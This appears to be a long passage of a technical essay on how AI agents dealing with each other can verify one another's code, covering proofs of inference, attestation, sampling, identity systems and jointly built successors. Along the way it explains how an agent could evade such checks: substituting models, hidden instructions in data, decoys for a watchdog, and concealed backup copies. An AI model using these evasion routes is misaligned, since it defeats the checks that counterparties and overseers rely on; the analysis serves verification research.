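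One test of the method used GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It checked whether the model's prediction of the next token would stay the same if the numbers representing the input text changed slightly. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. It gets its guarantees by multiplying an error estimate by a safety factor, here 2. Lowering the factor to 1.5 raised the share to 54%, but some certificates in the experiments at that setting were wrong. With a factor of 2, the study found no wrong certificates for GPT-2 or for a smaller model, across 150 samples at three radii each. By the 3/n rule, finding no errors in 150 samples is still consistent with an error rate of up to 2%.

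These certificates cover one token of output and input changes that are almost certainly too small to turn one word into another. Bob's agent has about 400 times as many active parameters, may write a million tokens, and will receive messages that Alice has never seen.

Interpretability can also provide weaker evidence. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to detect signs of deception, for example, in a network's internal activity. A probe may reveal a plan that the agent doesn't carry out during the test, so Alice can learn more from each test. But she has to estimate the probe's reliability from examples, and she may have no examples of this agent cheating. At present, interpretability is more useful for flagging a suspicious run than for showing that an agent will never defect.

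### What past behavior can rule out

A counterparty without an agent's weights may still have a long record of its behavior. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what such a record implies about the agent's decisions in a new environment. Their assumptions favor the observer. They assume that the agent has an internal model of causes and effects and always picks the best decision according to that model. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watched the agent, and that the observer sees how well each decision turned out by the agent's own standard.

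Even then, the observer may still be unable to predict the agent's next choice. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, to maximize the number of patients who recover. Two out of every five patients have good blood pressure. Of those two, both recover with A and one recovers with B. All patients then start taking a second drug that gives them good blood pressure, and the observer tries to predict which treatment the AI will choose.

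1. For the two patients who already had good blood pressure, nothing changes. A still cures both and B cures one.
2. The record doesn't show how the other three respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. Each treatment might cure none of them or all of them.
3. A therefore cures between two and five patients out of five, and B cures between one and four.
4. The AI may believe that A cures up to four more patients than B, or that B cures up to two more than A. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen.

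The observer could rule out B if the new situation had been more common in the record. With the same recovery rates, more than two thirds of the patients would need to have had good blood pressure already. Bellot and colleagues prove an exact condition for ruling out a decision when the observer knows which variables will change and what their new values will be. Records from several environments narrow the range further. But if the observer knows only that something will change, not how, no record can rule out any decision.

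Weaker assumptions widen the range in the medical example. The table gives the largest advantage the AI might believe each treatment has, in percentage points of patients cured.

| What the observer can assume | Advantage of A, at most | Advantage of B, at most |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's model fits the record exactly | 80 | 40 |
| The AI's model fits the record approximately | 88 | 55 |
| The AI has a goal of its own, which a recovery satisfies at least 90% of the time | 82 | 64 |
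| The AI has a goal of its own, with no known link to recovery | 100 | 100 |

In the last two rows, the advantage is in terms of the AI's own goal. The last row is the most worrying for a counterparty. If Alice doesn't know what Bob's agent is trying to achieve, then in this framework its record doesn't rule out anything it might do in a new environment. So a record of small honest deals may do little to help her predict whether the agent will be honest in a much larger one.

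With the weights, Alice can describe a situation to a copy of the agent and see what the copy does, instead of waiting for the situation to occur. The limits of predicting from past behavior then matter mainly for situations she can't foresee or imitate convincingly. Bellot and colleagues also show that partial knowledge of how causes and effects are related narrows the range of possible decisions, and argue that it is therefore important to design or infer an agent's world model.

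### Making an agent easier to predict

Bob could help Alice by making his agent more legible, meaning easier for others to analyze. One way is to put a short program between the neural network and the outside world. If the program blocks every payment above $100, Alice can prove, without understanding the network, that the agent will never make a larger payment through that channel. But Bob then can't use the agent for larger payments through that channel, even when he and Alice both want one. The limit also doesn't help Alice predict what a long series of $100 payments might lead to.

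He could also let a short program such as DUPOC handle a single deal, then return control to the network. The agent keeps its full abilities for everything else. Within the deal, however, it handles surprises as badly as any simple program, and an opponent may find a bug to exploit. Alice also has to check that the network can't undermine the deal in some other way while the program carries it out.

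Making the network itself provable is likely to take more computing. Developers can train an image classifier so that a verifier can prove that slight changes to an image don't alter its label. The 2026 contest used some of the best networks of this kind. The table shows three of them, all trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image.

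| Network and size of change | Correct label | Correct label with proof | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Greater width, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

Ordinary networks label well over 90% of these images correctly. Even the best network in the table is several points less accurate, and protecting a network against larger changes lowers accuracy far more. The wider network is more accurate than the standard one, but the verifier found fewer proofs for it. The verifier also ran out of time on many more images with the wider network, so that network may not be less reliable. On a second set of images, the wider network had slightly higher accuracy and slightly more proofs, so greater ability doesn't always make proofs harder to find.

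These figures come from small image classifiers, and the figures for a language model agent could be quite different. It is also harder for a network to withstand every small change to an image than for an agent to keep one promise. Still, even a small loss of ability may be too much for an agent that competes with less legible rivals.

Two networks can also behave identically but differ in how hard they are to analyze. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. The two best verifiers in 2026 still solved all 120 problems in the set based on it, while the simple baseline solved 52. Bob can therefore make his network easier to analyze, without making it less capable, by avoiding needless complexity. He and Alice also benefit from agreeing on a standard format, because he then doesn't have to adapt his agent to each counterparty's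 tools.

The short programs offer the clearest gain, because Alice may be able to check one in seconds. She then has to make sure that Bob's agent is running that program.

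## Proving which program is running

Suppose Alice reads a short program of Bob's and establishes that it will cooperate with hers. A program game runs the code Bob submitted, but in a real deal Bob runs the code himself, so he could show Alice one program and use another.

A digital signature doesn't prove which program is running. Bob's agent can sign its messages with a secret key, and Alice can check the signatures, but any program that has the key can produce them. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Binding Agent ID* that someone who steals an agent's key can therefore run malicious code under its name.

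Alice needs evidence about the code itself. She can ask for a cryptographic proof, rely on a chip that reports which software it loaded, or repeat some of the agent's work and compare results.

### Committing to a program and proving its output

Binding Agent ID (BAID) is an identity system for agents from different organizations that deal with each other, for example when one company's agent buys laptops from another's. It uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs an ordinary program and produces a proof that the program ran correctly. The check has four steps.

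1. **Commit.** Bob computes a commitment C_P from his program P. This is a short fingerprint, and finding a second program with the same fingerprint is infeasible. He publishes it on a blockchain, a shared public record that nobody can quietly rewrite.
2. **Run.** The virtual machine runs P on a public input x_pub and a private input x_prv. It records its own state after every instruction.
3. **Prove.** Bob's software turns the machine's rules into equations that the recorded states must satisfy, and produces a proof that they do.
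4. **Verify.** Alice checks the proof against C_P, the public input and the output y. She doesn't need the private input.

The proof establishes what Lin and colleagues call the execution relation:

P(x_pub, x_prv) = y and CommitProg(P) = C_P

The first part means that the program gives output y on these inputs, and the second means that it is the program Bob committed to. The proof system has to be complete, so that an honest prover can always produce a proof that Alice will accept. It also has to be sound, so that if the relation is false, no prover with realistic computing power can produce an acceptable proof, except with negligible probability. So if Bob runs a defector instead of the committed program, he can't prove that its output came from P, even though he has the right key.

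The private input leaves a loophole. If P cooperates when its private input is 1 and defects when it is 0, Bob can produce a valid proof for either action. BAID narrows the loophole by publishing a hash (a fingerprint of the same kind) of the agent's configuration and requiring a proof that the local configuration matches the hash.

The loophole reappears in BAID's check that the agent's owner is present. The program compares numbers computed from a camera image of the owner's face with numbers stored earlier, and proves that the two sets are similar. The proof doesn't show that the first set came from a camera. Lin and colleagues want BAID to withstand an attacker who controls the machine, but such an attacker could read the stored numbers and enter them as both sets.

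BAID makes each turn's proof include a check of the previous one, so Bob can't skip or reorder turns without breaking the chain of proofs. The language model runs on a remote server. BAID proves that a reply came from that server over an encrypted connection, and that the agent's program handled the reply correctly. It doesn't prove which model the server ran, and for most agents the model makes the important decisions.

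Lin and colleagues measured a prototype on a laptop-class Apple M1 chip.

| Step | Time to run | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner check | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration check | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Third turn | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

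Proving which program ran takes roughly 1,700 to 2,600 times as long as running it, and Bob does nearly all of that computation. According to the paper's appendix, proofs should stay the same size, but the measured proofs grow by about 250 KB with each step. At that rate, a 100-turn conversation would need a proof of about 25 MB.

### Using a proof in a deal

Bob can only produce a proof after the program has run, so it doesn't help Alice predict his move unless moves without a valid proof don't count. For example, the two agents could deal through an automatic payment contract that rejects any instruction the committed program didn't produce. If Alice has already established that this program will cooperate, Bob can only cooperate or fail to move, and the contract can specify what happens if he doesn't move.

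Programs that use randomness need an extra safeguard. If Bob's program cooperates 95% of the time, he could rerun it until it defects, which would take 20 runs on average, and submit only that run with its valid proof. The contract can prevent this by drawing the random numbers from a public source after Bob has committed to his program and private input.

### Why checking can be cheaper than running

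Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose Bob claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns. The ordinary method takes 64 billion multiplications. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster check in 1977:

1. Bob commits to C.
2. Alice picks a random list r of 4,000 numbers.
3. She computes B × r, multiplies the result by A, and separately computes C × r. This takes about 48 million multiplications.
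4. She accepts if A × (B × r) equals C × r.

If C is correct, the two results always agree. If even one entry is wrong, the chance that they agree is about one in two billion when all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near two billion.

Bob has to commit to C before he sees r, or he could choose errors that cancel out. Modern proof systems avoid this exchange of messages by computing the random numbers from a hash of what Bob has committed to. They also use more general checks, such as the sumcheck protocol, which verifies a huge sum without adding up its terms.

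Other parts of a language model are harder to prove. One is softmax, which turns each earlier token's relevance score into a proportion. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for four models with one to two billion parameters.

### What a proof costs for a language model

*Sable* (2026) compares several recent systems by their proving time per parameter and token. The table shows its figures converted to seconds per billion parameters and 1,000 tokens. For the two mixture-of-experts models, the figures count only active parameters.

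| System | Model | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.48–0.75 |
| Sable | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters, mixture of experts | about 3.4–6.2 |
| FlashProve | A much larger mixture of experts | 0.56 |

Sable's improvement over zkLLM is large, but some of it comes from hardware. Sable ran on a chip with 3.5 times as many cores as the one zkLLM used, and the cores run faster. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge yet, so it suits developers who don't mind that the proof might reveal something about the weights.

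At FlashProve's rate, one chip would need about 7.6 hours to prove a million-token run of the previous section's agent, which has 49 billion active parameters. The run takes 100 seconds at full speed, so the proof needs about 270 times as much chip time. At zkLLM's rate, the proof would take 17 days. Even 7.6 hours is too low, because FlashProve's measurement used a context of only 1,024 tokens, and the work of relating tokens to earlier ones grows with the square of the context length.

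*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a faster method that proves less. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. The lightweight method takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to every intermediate value in the network. It then reveals only the values along a selected path, which Alice can check in about 12 milliseconds. But a single check can miss an error elsewhere in the network, so her confidence depends on how many paths she examines and whether Bob could have predicted them.

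Some published proving times are projections. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model's computation layer by layer, projects about two minutes for a model the size of GPT-2 on 12 graphics chips. It measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, a sixth of GPT-2's. Another system, zkGPT, did prove GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor, but the number of tokens this covered is not reported.

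Bob can also prove how he made the model. In *VeriLoRA* (2025), proving a step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking the proof took under four seconds. Committing to the larger model's weights took another nine minutes. Such a proof could show Alice that Bob used an agreed method to adapt a model she already knows. She would still need evidence that the adapted model is the one making the deal.

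### A weak verifier that questions a strong prover

All these proofs concern exact calculations. Alice may also want to check a claim that she can't turn into equations, such as whether a program matches its English description. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train a weak model to check such claims by questioning a stronger, untrusted model.

The idea comes from the theory of interactive proofs, which dates from 1985. A verifier with limited computing power exchanges messages with a powerful prover, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The method is valid if it meets two conditions, where the error rates ε_c and ε_s add up to less than 1:

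- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, the verifier accepts it with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does.

Hammond and Adam-Day model this as a game. The verifier tries to minimize the sum of its worst-case error on true claims and its worst-case error on false ones, while the prover tries to get every claim accepted. They prove that the two strategies form a valid proof system exactly when the strategies are an approximate equilibrium of the game in which the verifier commits first. Because it commits first, the verifier must prepare for the most effective lies its questions would allow.

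In the simpler experiment, the models had to decide whether two networks of points and lines were the same apart from their labels. The verifier could pick a point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Verifiers too small to solve the problem alone gained the most from asking.

The harder experiment used GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to judge whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the best protocols were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained to work alone. Some of that advantage may reflect poor training of the lone verifier. When Hammond and Adam-Day changed the training to stop verifiers from rejecting programs too often, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average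 accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little.

Training also falls short of the soundness condition, which must hold against every possible prover. The experiment tested each verifier only against the prover it had trained with, and a differently built prover might mislead it in ways it had not encountered. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the method does not guarantee safety and that it involves training a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

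In a deal, this kind of questioning could help Alice judge whether Bob's program keeps a promise, but it wouldn't show that Bob is running that program.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation uses hardware to identify the software on a distant machine. It doesn't prove each calculation, so it is far cheaper than a proof of execution. The details vary by manufacturer, but the check usually works as follows:

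1. **Measurement.** When Bob's machine loads the agent, the hardware or a piece of software that it has already measured computes a hash of the code. It stores the hash where the agent can't change it.
2. **Challenge.** Alice sends a random number that she has never used before.
3. **Signature.** The chip signs a report containing the hash and Alice's number, using a key that never leaves the hardware.
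4. **Comparison.** Alice checks that the manufacturer certified the key and that the report contains her number. She then compares the hash with the hash of the program she approved.

The random number stops Bob from reusing an old report from when the machine ran the right program. He could still forward Alice's challenge to a machine running the right program and conduct the deal on another one. To prevent this, the report should include a public key that the measured program has just created. Alice then accepts only messages signed with the matching secret key, which stays inside the measured program.

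The hash is useful only if Alice knows which program it belongs to. She can compile the published source code and check that she gets the same hash, or rely on someone who has. The measurement must also cover everything that affects the agent's behavior. If it covers the software that runs the model but not the weights, Bob can replace the weights and get the same report. The measurement normally describes the software as it was when loaded, so it won't reveal instructions the agent reads later.

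Several large services already use attestation. Phones running the messaging app Signal use it to check the server software that looks up their contacts. Apple's devices use it to check the company's Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle AI requests, and refuse to send data to a server whose software isn't in a public log. In both cases the user's device checks the company's machines, much as Alice wants to check Bob's.

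In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that the protected mode slowed a language model by less than 7% for most typical queries, and by close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the slowdown came from moving data between the main processor and the graphics chip. The protected mode is far faster than a proof that takes hundreds of times as long as the run, but Alice has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Physical attacks have defeated some of this hardware, which is a particular problem when Bob owns the machine.

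### Re-running a sample of the outputs

If Alice has the approved program and enough computing power, she can repeat part of the agent's work. If Bob wants to keep the weights private, a third party they both trust can do this instead.

1. For every output, Bob stores the input and any random numbers the program used. He commits to all of these records.
2. Alice then chooses 1% of the outputs at random.
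3. She runs the approved program on the stored inputs.
4. She compares her results with Bob's.

Bob must commit before he learns which outputs she will check. If he replaces k outputs with another program's, the chance that she checks at least one replacement is 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

| Outputs Bob replaced | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

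If Alice re-runs 1% of the outputs, the total number of outputs makes almost no difference to Bob's risk. Replacing 300 outputs is about as risky for him among a million, where she re-runs 10,000, as among 10,000, where she re-runs 100.

The first row shows why sampling works badly for a single important deal. With the standard payoffs, Bob gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator. If Alice checks 1% of deals, the penalty for cheating must exceed 100 to deter him. He could put down a deposit of that size, but someone would have to hold it and decide whether he cheated.

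A re-run can be faster than the original. The agent had to generate its text one token at a time, but Alice already has the text, so she can process many tokens together and see what the model would have chosen at each point. For the million-token run above, her re-run would take closer to the 100 seconds possible at full speed than to the three hours the agent needed. Alice can only check a run after it happens, so sampling lets her punish cheating but not prevent it.

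### Honest runs that don't match

Re-running a program honestly may give a different result because rounding depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding the 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

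Real chips keep more digits, but the order of their additions varies with the chip, the software and how many requests they process together, so their results can differ slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Alice should therefore feed Bob's own text into the model and compare the model's choice with Bob's at each token, so that one early difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. She also has to allow for small differences.

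This tolerance makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose 2% of honest outputs fail to match, Bob replaces 1% of his outputs with ones that never match, and Alice checks 1,000 outputs.

- If Bob is honest, she expects 20 mismatches, and chance alone will often produce anything from 11 to 29.
- If Bob cheats, she expects about 30.

If the verifier accuses Bob only when she finds more than 29 mismatches, she catches him cheating about half the time. Without rounding differences, she would expect ten mismatches from a cheat and none from an honest agent, so she would almost certainly catch him. Bob could also use a slightly altered model whose outputs stay within her tolerance.

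Cryptographic proofs avoid the problem by specifying the arithmetic exactly. *Sable* fixes how the model rounds at every step, and zkLLM replaces some functions with approximations. Such a proof covers only that version of the model, so Bob has to use the same version for the deal. The operators of two machines could likewise agree on a fixed order of operations, which would make re-runs match exactly but might slow the model down.

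### Testing a model from outside

Even without Bob's records, Alice can test the model he offers by sending it questions and comparing its answers with the approved model's. Because a language model's answers are partly random, she has to compare how often each answer appears.

Suppose the approved model answers yes to a question 70% of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 60% of the time. Alice needs about 240 answers to tell which one she is talking to, with a 5% chance of error either way. If the substitute answers yes 69% of the time, she needs about 23,000. She needs fewer answers if she asks questions on which the two models differ a lot, but she can search for those only if she can guess what the substitute is.

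These tests can catch a provider that saves money by serving a smaller model to everyone. They are much weaker against Bob if he can recognize the test questions, because he can answer those with the approved model and use the substitute for the deal. A copy of the approved model that he altered to behave differently only in the deal would also pass, for the same reason that a targeted deviation escapes black-box testing.

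### What the agent-identity systems have tested

Several systems from 2026 combine checks of this kind into an identity that one agent can show another. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent an identifier on a blockchain and lets trusted issuers sign credentials about its model, tools and abilities. When two agents meet, one sends a random number and the other returns its credentials, signed together with that number.

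The credential for the model depends on a watermark, a statistical pattern that the owner builds into the model's text. The issuer sends the agent a new prompt and looks for the pattern in the reply. An agent that runs a different model could forward the prompt to the genuine one and pass. An agent could also switch models after receiving the credential.

AgentDID also tests an agent's current state. It uses a small task to check whether the agent is working, and compares hashes of the conversation so far to check whether both sides have the same record of it. A matching hash doesn't rule out extra private instructions, since an agent that has them can still compute the hash of the shared conversation.

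Xu and colleagues built a working prototype on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. A full check took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran it or 50 pairs ran it at once, and registering an agent would cost about $0.88. They measured speed and cost, but they don't report trying to attack the system or testing the watermark, which they assume is secure in their security argument.

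*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's certificate, compares its model, tools and written instructions with approved versions, and uses rules to block some actions. Nguyen and Husain ran 14 kinds of attack on agents built with five language models, adding the checks one group at a time. The table shows the share of attempts that failed for four of these attacks.

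| Attack | No checks | With identity, certificate and configuration checks |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Replace one of its tools | 79% | 100% |
| Rewrite its instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Hide instructions in the data it reads | 51% | 52% |

The first three results show that an agent's own caution is a poor substitute for checking its configuration. A replacement model does its job normally, so its behavior doesn't reveal the swap. Nguyen and Husain ran 11 of the attacks at every stage of checking, and the share that failed rose from 40% with no checks to 80% with the full set.

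But the checks were simple comparisons and hashes inside a simulation, where all the organizations ran as one process on one computer. Nguyen and Husain didn't measure program files or host machines, and they used no attestation hardware. Each simulated organization also checked its own agent before letting it answer, rather than checking a stranger's. They separately released software that lets the receiving organization check the caller, using a report signed by the caller's host. If Bob controls that host, he can make it sign a false report. The attack results come from the simulation, not the released software.

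*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) ties an agent's identity to its weights. The agent is a tiny neural network whose 416 weights are computed from its secret key by a fixed formula. When the agent registers, it proves that its public key and a hash of its weights both come from that key. At each later step, it must sign its new state and prove that it computed that state from the previous one using weights that match the registered hash. A blockchain rejects any step that fails these checks.

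This deals directly with persistence, because the agent can't change its weights between steps. Suzuki ran the agent for 2.36 days on a test version of the Solana blockchain, with two restarts and no rejected steps. Scripted attacks that reused an old proof, signed with the wrong key or substituted other weights all failed. Suzuki wrote these scripts, so the failed attacks show that the checks work as designed, but not that an outside attacker would fail.

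A capable agent would be hard to build with this design, because the network's weights are in effect random numbers and training them would break the formula that ties them to the key. The host stores the secret key unencrypted, so anyone who copies it can impersonate the agent. In the basic version, the host chooses the network's input privately, which leaves the same loophole as the private input in BAID.

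### The right program may still defect

A program that always defects can pass all these checks, with a commitment, a valid proof for each action and a signed hardware report that all identify it correctly. Suzuki's agent is an extreme case. Anyone can verify that its weights haven't changed, but only its host knows what they are, so a counterparty can't use them to predict what the agent will do.

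Zero-knowledge proofs let Bob protect a valuable model, but a commitment to secret weights only identifies the program and doesn't let Alice examine it. She could trust an auditor who has seen the weights, and the proof would then show that Bob is running the program the auditor examined. Bob could also prove a fact about the program's behavior without revealing the program, if he can find such a proof.

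The last row of the ATI table shows a similar problem when the program is known. The agent had its approved model, tools and instructions, but hidden text in its data still misled it about half the time. To predict what an authentic agent will do, Alice also needs to know its inputs, or to know that it will behave acceptably whatever they are.

She can get that assurance for a short program. If she proves that Bob's code will cooperate with hers, and attestation shows that this code controls the deal, she has good reason to cooperate. For a large neural network, she can confirm the exact weights and still lack the computing power to predict their behavior. Even a perfect check of one machine doesn't rule out an undisclosed copy of the agent on another.

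## Building a shared successor or handing over a copy

Attestation and cryptographic proofs are meant to show what an existing agent is running. Alice's and Bob's agents could avoid the question by building a new agent together, so that both know its code from the start.

### Merging instead of trading

In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) compares two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has to keep its managers working in the owners' interests. Dai argues that AIs could avoid this problem too by creating a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it all their information and assets. They would have to check its goals only once, while building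 it, which he expects to be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

Dai thought that whole societies of AIs might merge into one this way. Minds that can't merge could rewrite themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party checking the changes. But that process might stop once only two groups remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

In later discussions on LessWrong, Dai credited Tim Freeman with a related method for proving an agent's source code. Bob's agent agrees to be replaced, and both agents watch the construction of a new agent that runs the stated code. Bob's old agent then gives the new one its resources and shuts down. Dai noticed that two agents could merge the same way if Alice's agent also handed over its resources and shut down. He called the technique secure joint construction. It works as follows:

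1. The two agents bargain until they agree on a decision procedure.
2. They build a machine to run it, at a site that both can monitor.
3. Each checks that the machine contains the agreed program.
4. Both transfer their resources to the machine.
5. Both shut down, and the machine makes all later decisions.

This deals with authenticity because Alice's agent sees the program being installed. It also helps with persistence, since Bob's old agent no longer controls anything it could use to break the deal. The agreed program must also prevent later changes to itself, or Alice's agent would know only what the successor was like when it was installed.

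Alice's agent has to predict how the successor will behave, but it doesn't have to work out the true goals of Bob's old agent. Watching the construction may not be enough to make that prediction. A jointly built large neural network would be as hard to predict as one Bob had built alone, but the two agents can choose a simpler design.

### Making the transfer safe

Bob's agent might help build the machine and then keep its resources. Dai has the machine's program cover this case. In his model, a construction service builds a machine from the program that both agents submit. An agent that transfers its resources lets the machine choose its move in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The machine cooperates if both agents have transferred their resources. If only one has, the machine defects on that agent's behalf. An agent that withholds its resources chooses its own move, which is assumed to be defection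 in the table.

| | Bob's agent transfers | Bob's agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's agent transfers** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice's agent withholds** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Once the machine exists, neither agent can lose by transferring. But it is still an equilibrium for both to withhold, because an agent gains nothing by transferring alone.

Transferring real assets is harder than making a choice in a game. The agents could transfer them in a hundred installments, so that each agent risks only 1% at a time, but they can't divide a license or an obligation to a third party. An agent could also keep a backup of itself that starts up after the transfer. One participant in the discussions suggested designing the process so that any deviation helps the other side. Another replied that, in his business experience, almost every deal includes some cheating and the cheating is always new. If he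 is right, the agents can't list every deviation in advance.

### Whether this differs from exchanging source code

Dai conjectured that agents can reach the same agreements by merging as by reading each other's source code. He expected agents that know each other's code to adopt a common decision procedure, and machines that all run the same procedure can be seen as a single machine in several places. A critic argued that two communicating agents are a single process even before they merge. On this view, supervised rebuilding is just another way to enforce a promise about source code.

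Participants tested the conjecture on a simplified merger game, in which each player names a joint plan and a fallback strategy. If the plans match, the players carry out the plan. Otherwise, each uses its fallback. Any plan that gives both players at least their minimax payoff can be an equilibrium, because the fallbacks can punish a player who names a different plan. The participants argued that program games allow the same outcomes, as long as both kinds of game allow plans that depend on a shared random choice.

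Programs can make such a choice without a public source of random numbers. Suppose Alice and Bob want to toss a coin for an asset they can't divide. Each submits the same program with a randomly chosen 0 or 1 attached. The programs add the two numbers, and Alice gets the asset if the sum is even. Neither player can bias the result if they submit at the same time, but if Bob sees Alice's number first, he can pick the number that makes him win.

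The equivalence concerns which agreements are possible, not how hard they are to carry out. If each agent is rebuilt separately, one has to go first. It can make its promises conditional on the other's rebuilding, but the two new agents still have to recognize each other over a channel that someone might block. Building a single shared machine avoids this problem. Dai acknowledged assuming the technology for either approach.

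### What the successor should want

Joint construction enforces an agreement but doesn't help the agents reach one. Even a weighted average of their goals can be unsuitable. For example, if the successor has to divide $100 and each agent cares only about its own side's share, no choice of weights makes the successor prefer an equal split. It gives Alice everything if her agent's goal has more than half the weight, and Bob everything if it has less than half. At exactly half, every division is equally good.

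The agents could let a coin toss decide whose goal gets more weight. They should toss it only after both have transferred their resources, since the loser would otherwise want to back out.

Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) argues more generally that two agents that are rational by the standards of decision theory may refuse to merge into a rational agent, yet both agree to merge into an irrational one. In the example above, they might want a successor that prefers a fair coin toss to either certain outcome. Standard decision theory doesn't allow that preference, because a gamble can't be better than all of its possible results. Choosing the weights by a coin toss avoids the problem, because the successor has ordinary goals once the coin has landed.

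### Trusting the construction site

Both agents also have to trust the tools they use, because watching the installation doesn't reveal whether those tools have been tampered with. If Bob supplies the chips, one might contain a hidden circuit that lets him take control later. If Alice supplies the compiler, it might insert instructions that aren't in the source code.

Rival states would have the same problem if they tried to check each other's AI projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several open research problems that also apply to a site where a shared successor is built. These include how to check that a scanned chip matches its published design and how to build small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure.

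Two agents with such a cluster could use it for every later deal instead of vetting a new site each time. But if someone has compromised the cluster, every deal made there is at risk.

### Handing over a copy

A less drastic option is for Bob to give Alice a copy of his agent, as Clifton and colleagues suggest AGIs might do. Alice can read the copy and run it as often as she likes, and Bob's agent doesn't have to shut down. She still needs to know whether the copy behaves as the original would, which is also a problem with simulation.

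The copy might be a fake. Bob could reduce this worry by giving Alice access to the machine his agent communicates from, or by running the agent on a server that a trusted third party controls.

Even if the copy is genuine, Alice learns about only one instance of the agent. Bob may have a more capable version elsewhere, or an offline copy that will start on a certain date. Suppose the copy Alice inspected agrees not to compete for a contract. If another copy bids, the first has kept its promise, but Alice is no better off.

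Inspection also puts Bob at risk, because Alice could keep the copy, extract trade secrets from it, or look for messages that make it accept bad terms. If she can also write to the machine, she could change the agent. Bob can keep a backup in case he loses the original, but that backup is the kind of extra copy Alice is worried about.

Bob could avoid most of this exposure by submitting a small negotiating program instead of his main agent. Alice submits one too, and the programs read each other in a closed environment that reveals only the result. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that studies conflict between powerful AIs, similarly suggests that AIs could make commitments through subagents that must follow auditable instructions. Bob's main agent stays private, but Alice still has to check that that agent can't undermine the deal.

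### A watchdog that reads both agents

The two agents could also build a watchdog program that inspects them both and discloses very little to either. In one informal proposal, each agent gives the watchdog permanent access to its own code and goals, and both can read the watchdog's source code but not its working memory. The watchdog looks for patterns on an agreed list of forbidden conduct and publishes either a warning or a statement that both agents currently comply.

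The watchdog helps with persistence because it keeps checking after the deal is made. It also responds sensibly to excessive complexity. If Bob's agent fills its code with useless text, the watchdog reports that it couldn't finish reading with its current computing budget. The agents can then raise the budget, Bob's agent can simplify its code, or Alice's agent can stop trusting Bob's.

A list of forbidden patterns works only for conduct that the watchdog can recognize in code. It might find an instruction to send money to a particular account, but it would have much more trouble finding a tendency to betray in a neural network's weights. A warning helps only if it arrives while Alice can still withdraw. Bob's agent may also deceive the watchdog by giving it a decoy to read.

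Short answers can still leak secrets if the agents can ask enough questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from about a million. The agents should therefore agree in advance on the questions and on how often the watchdog answers them.

A watchdog could also check secrets that are dangerous to reveal, such as a hidden advantage in a conflict. Alice's agent could promise Bob's agent a larger share if the watchdog confirms its claim to have such an advantage. One critic noted that Alice's agent must reveal some of its own code to make the promise believable. He also argued that the agents would need a neutral arbiter with control over all relevant resources before they could start bargaining, so they would have to agree to something close to a merger to find out what terms to merge on.

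### Running an agreed test on two secrets

Engineers have built a limited version of the watchdog for testing AI models. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret and the tester wants to keep the questions secret. They can run the test in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read.

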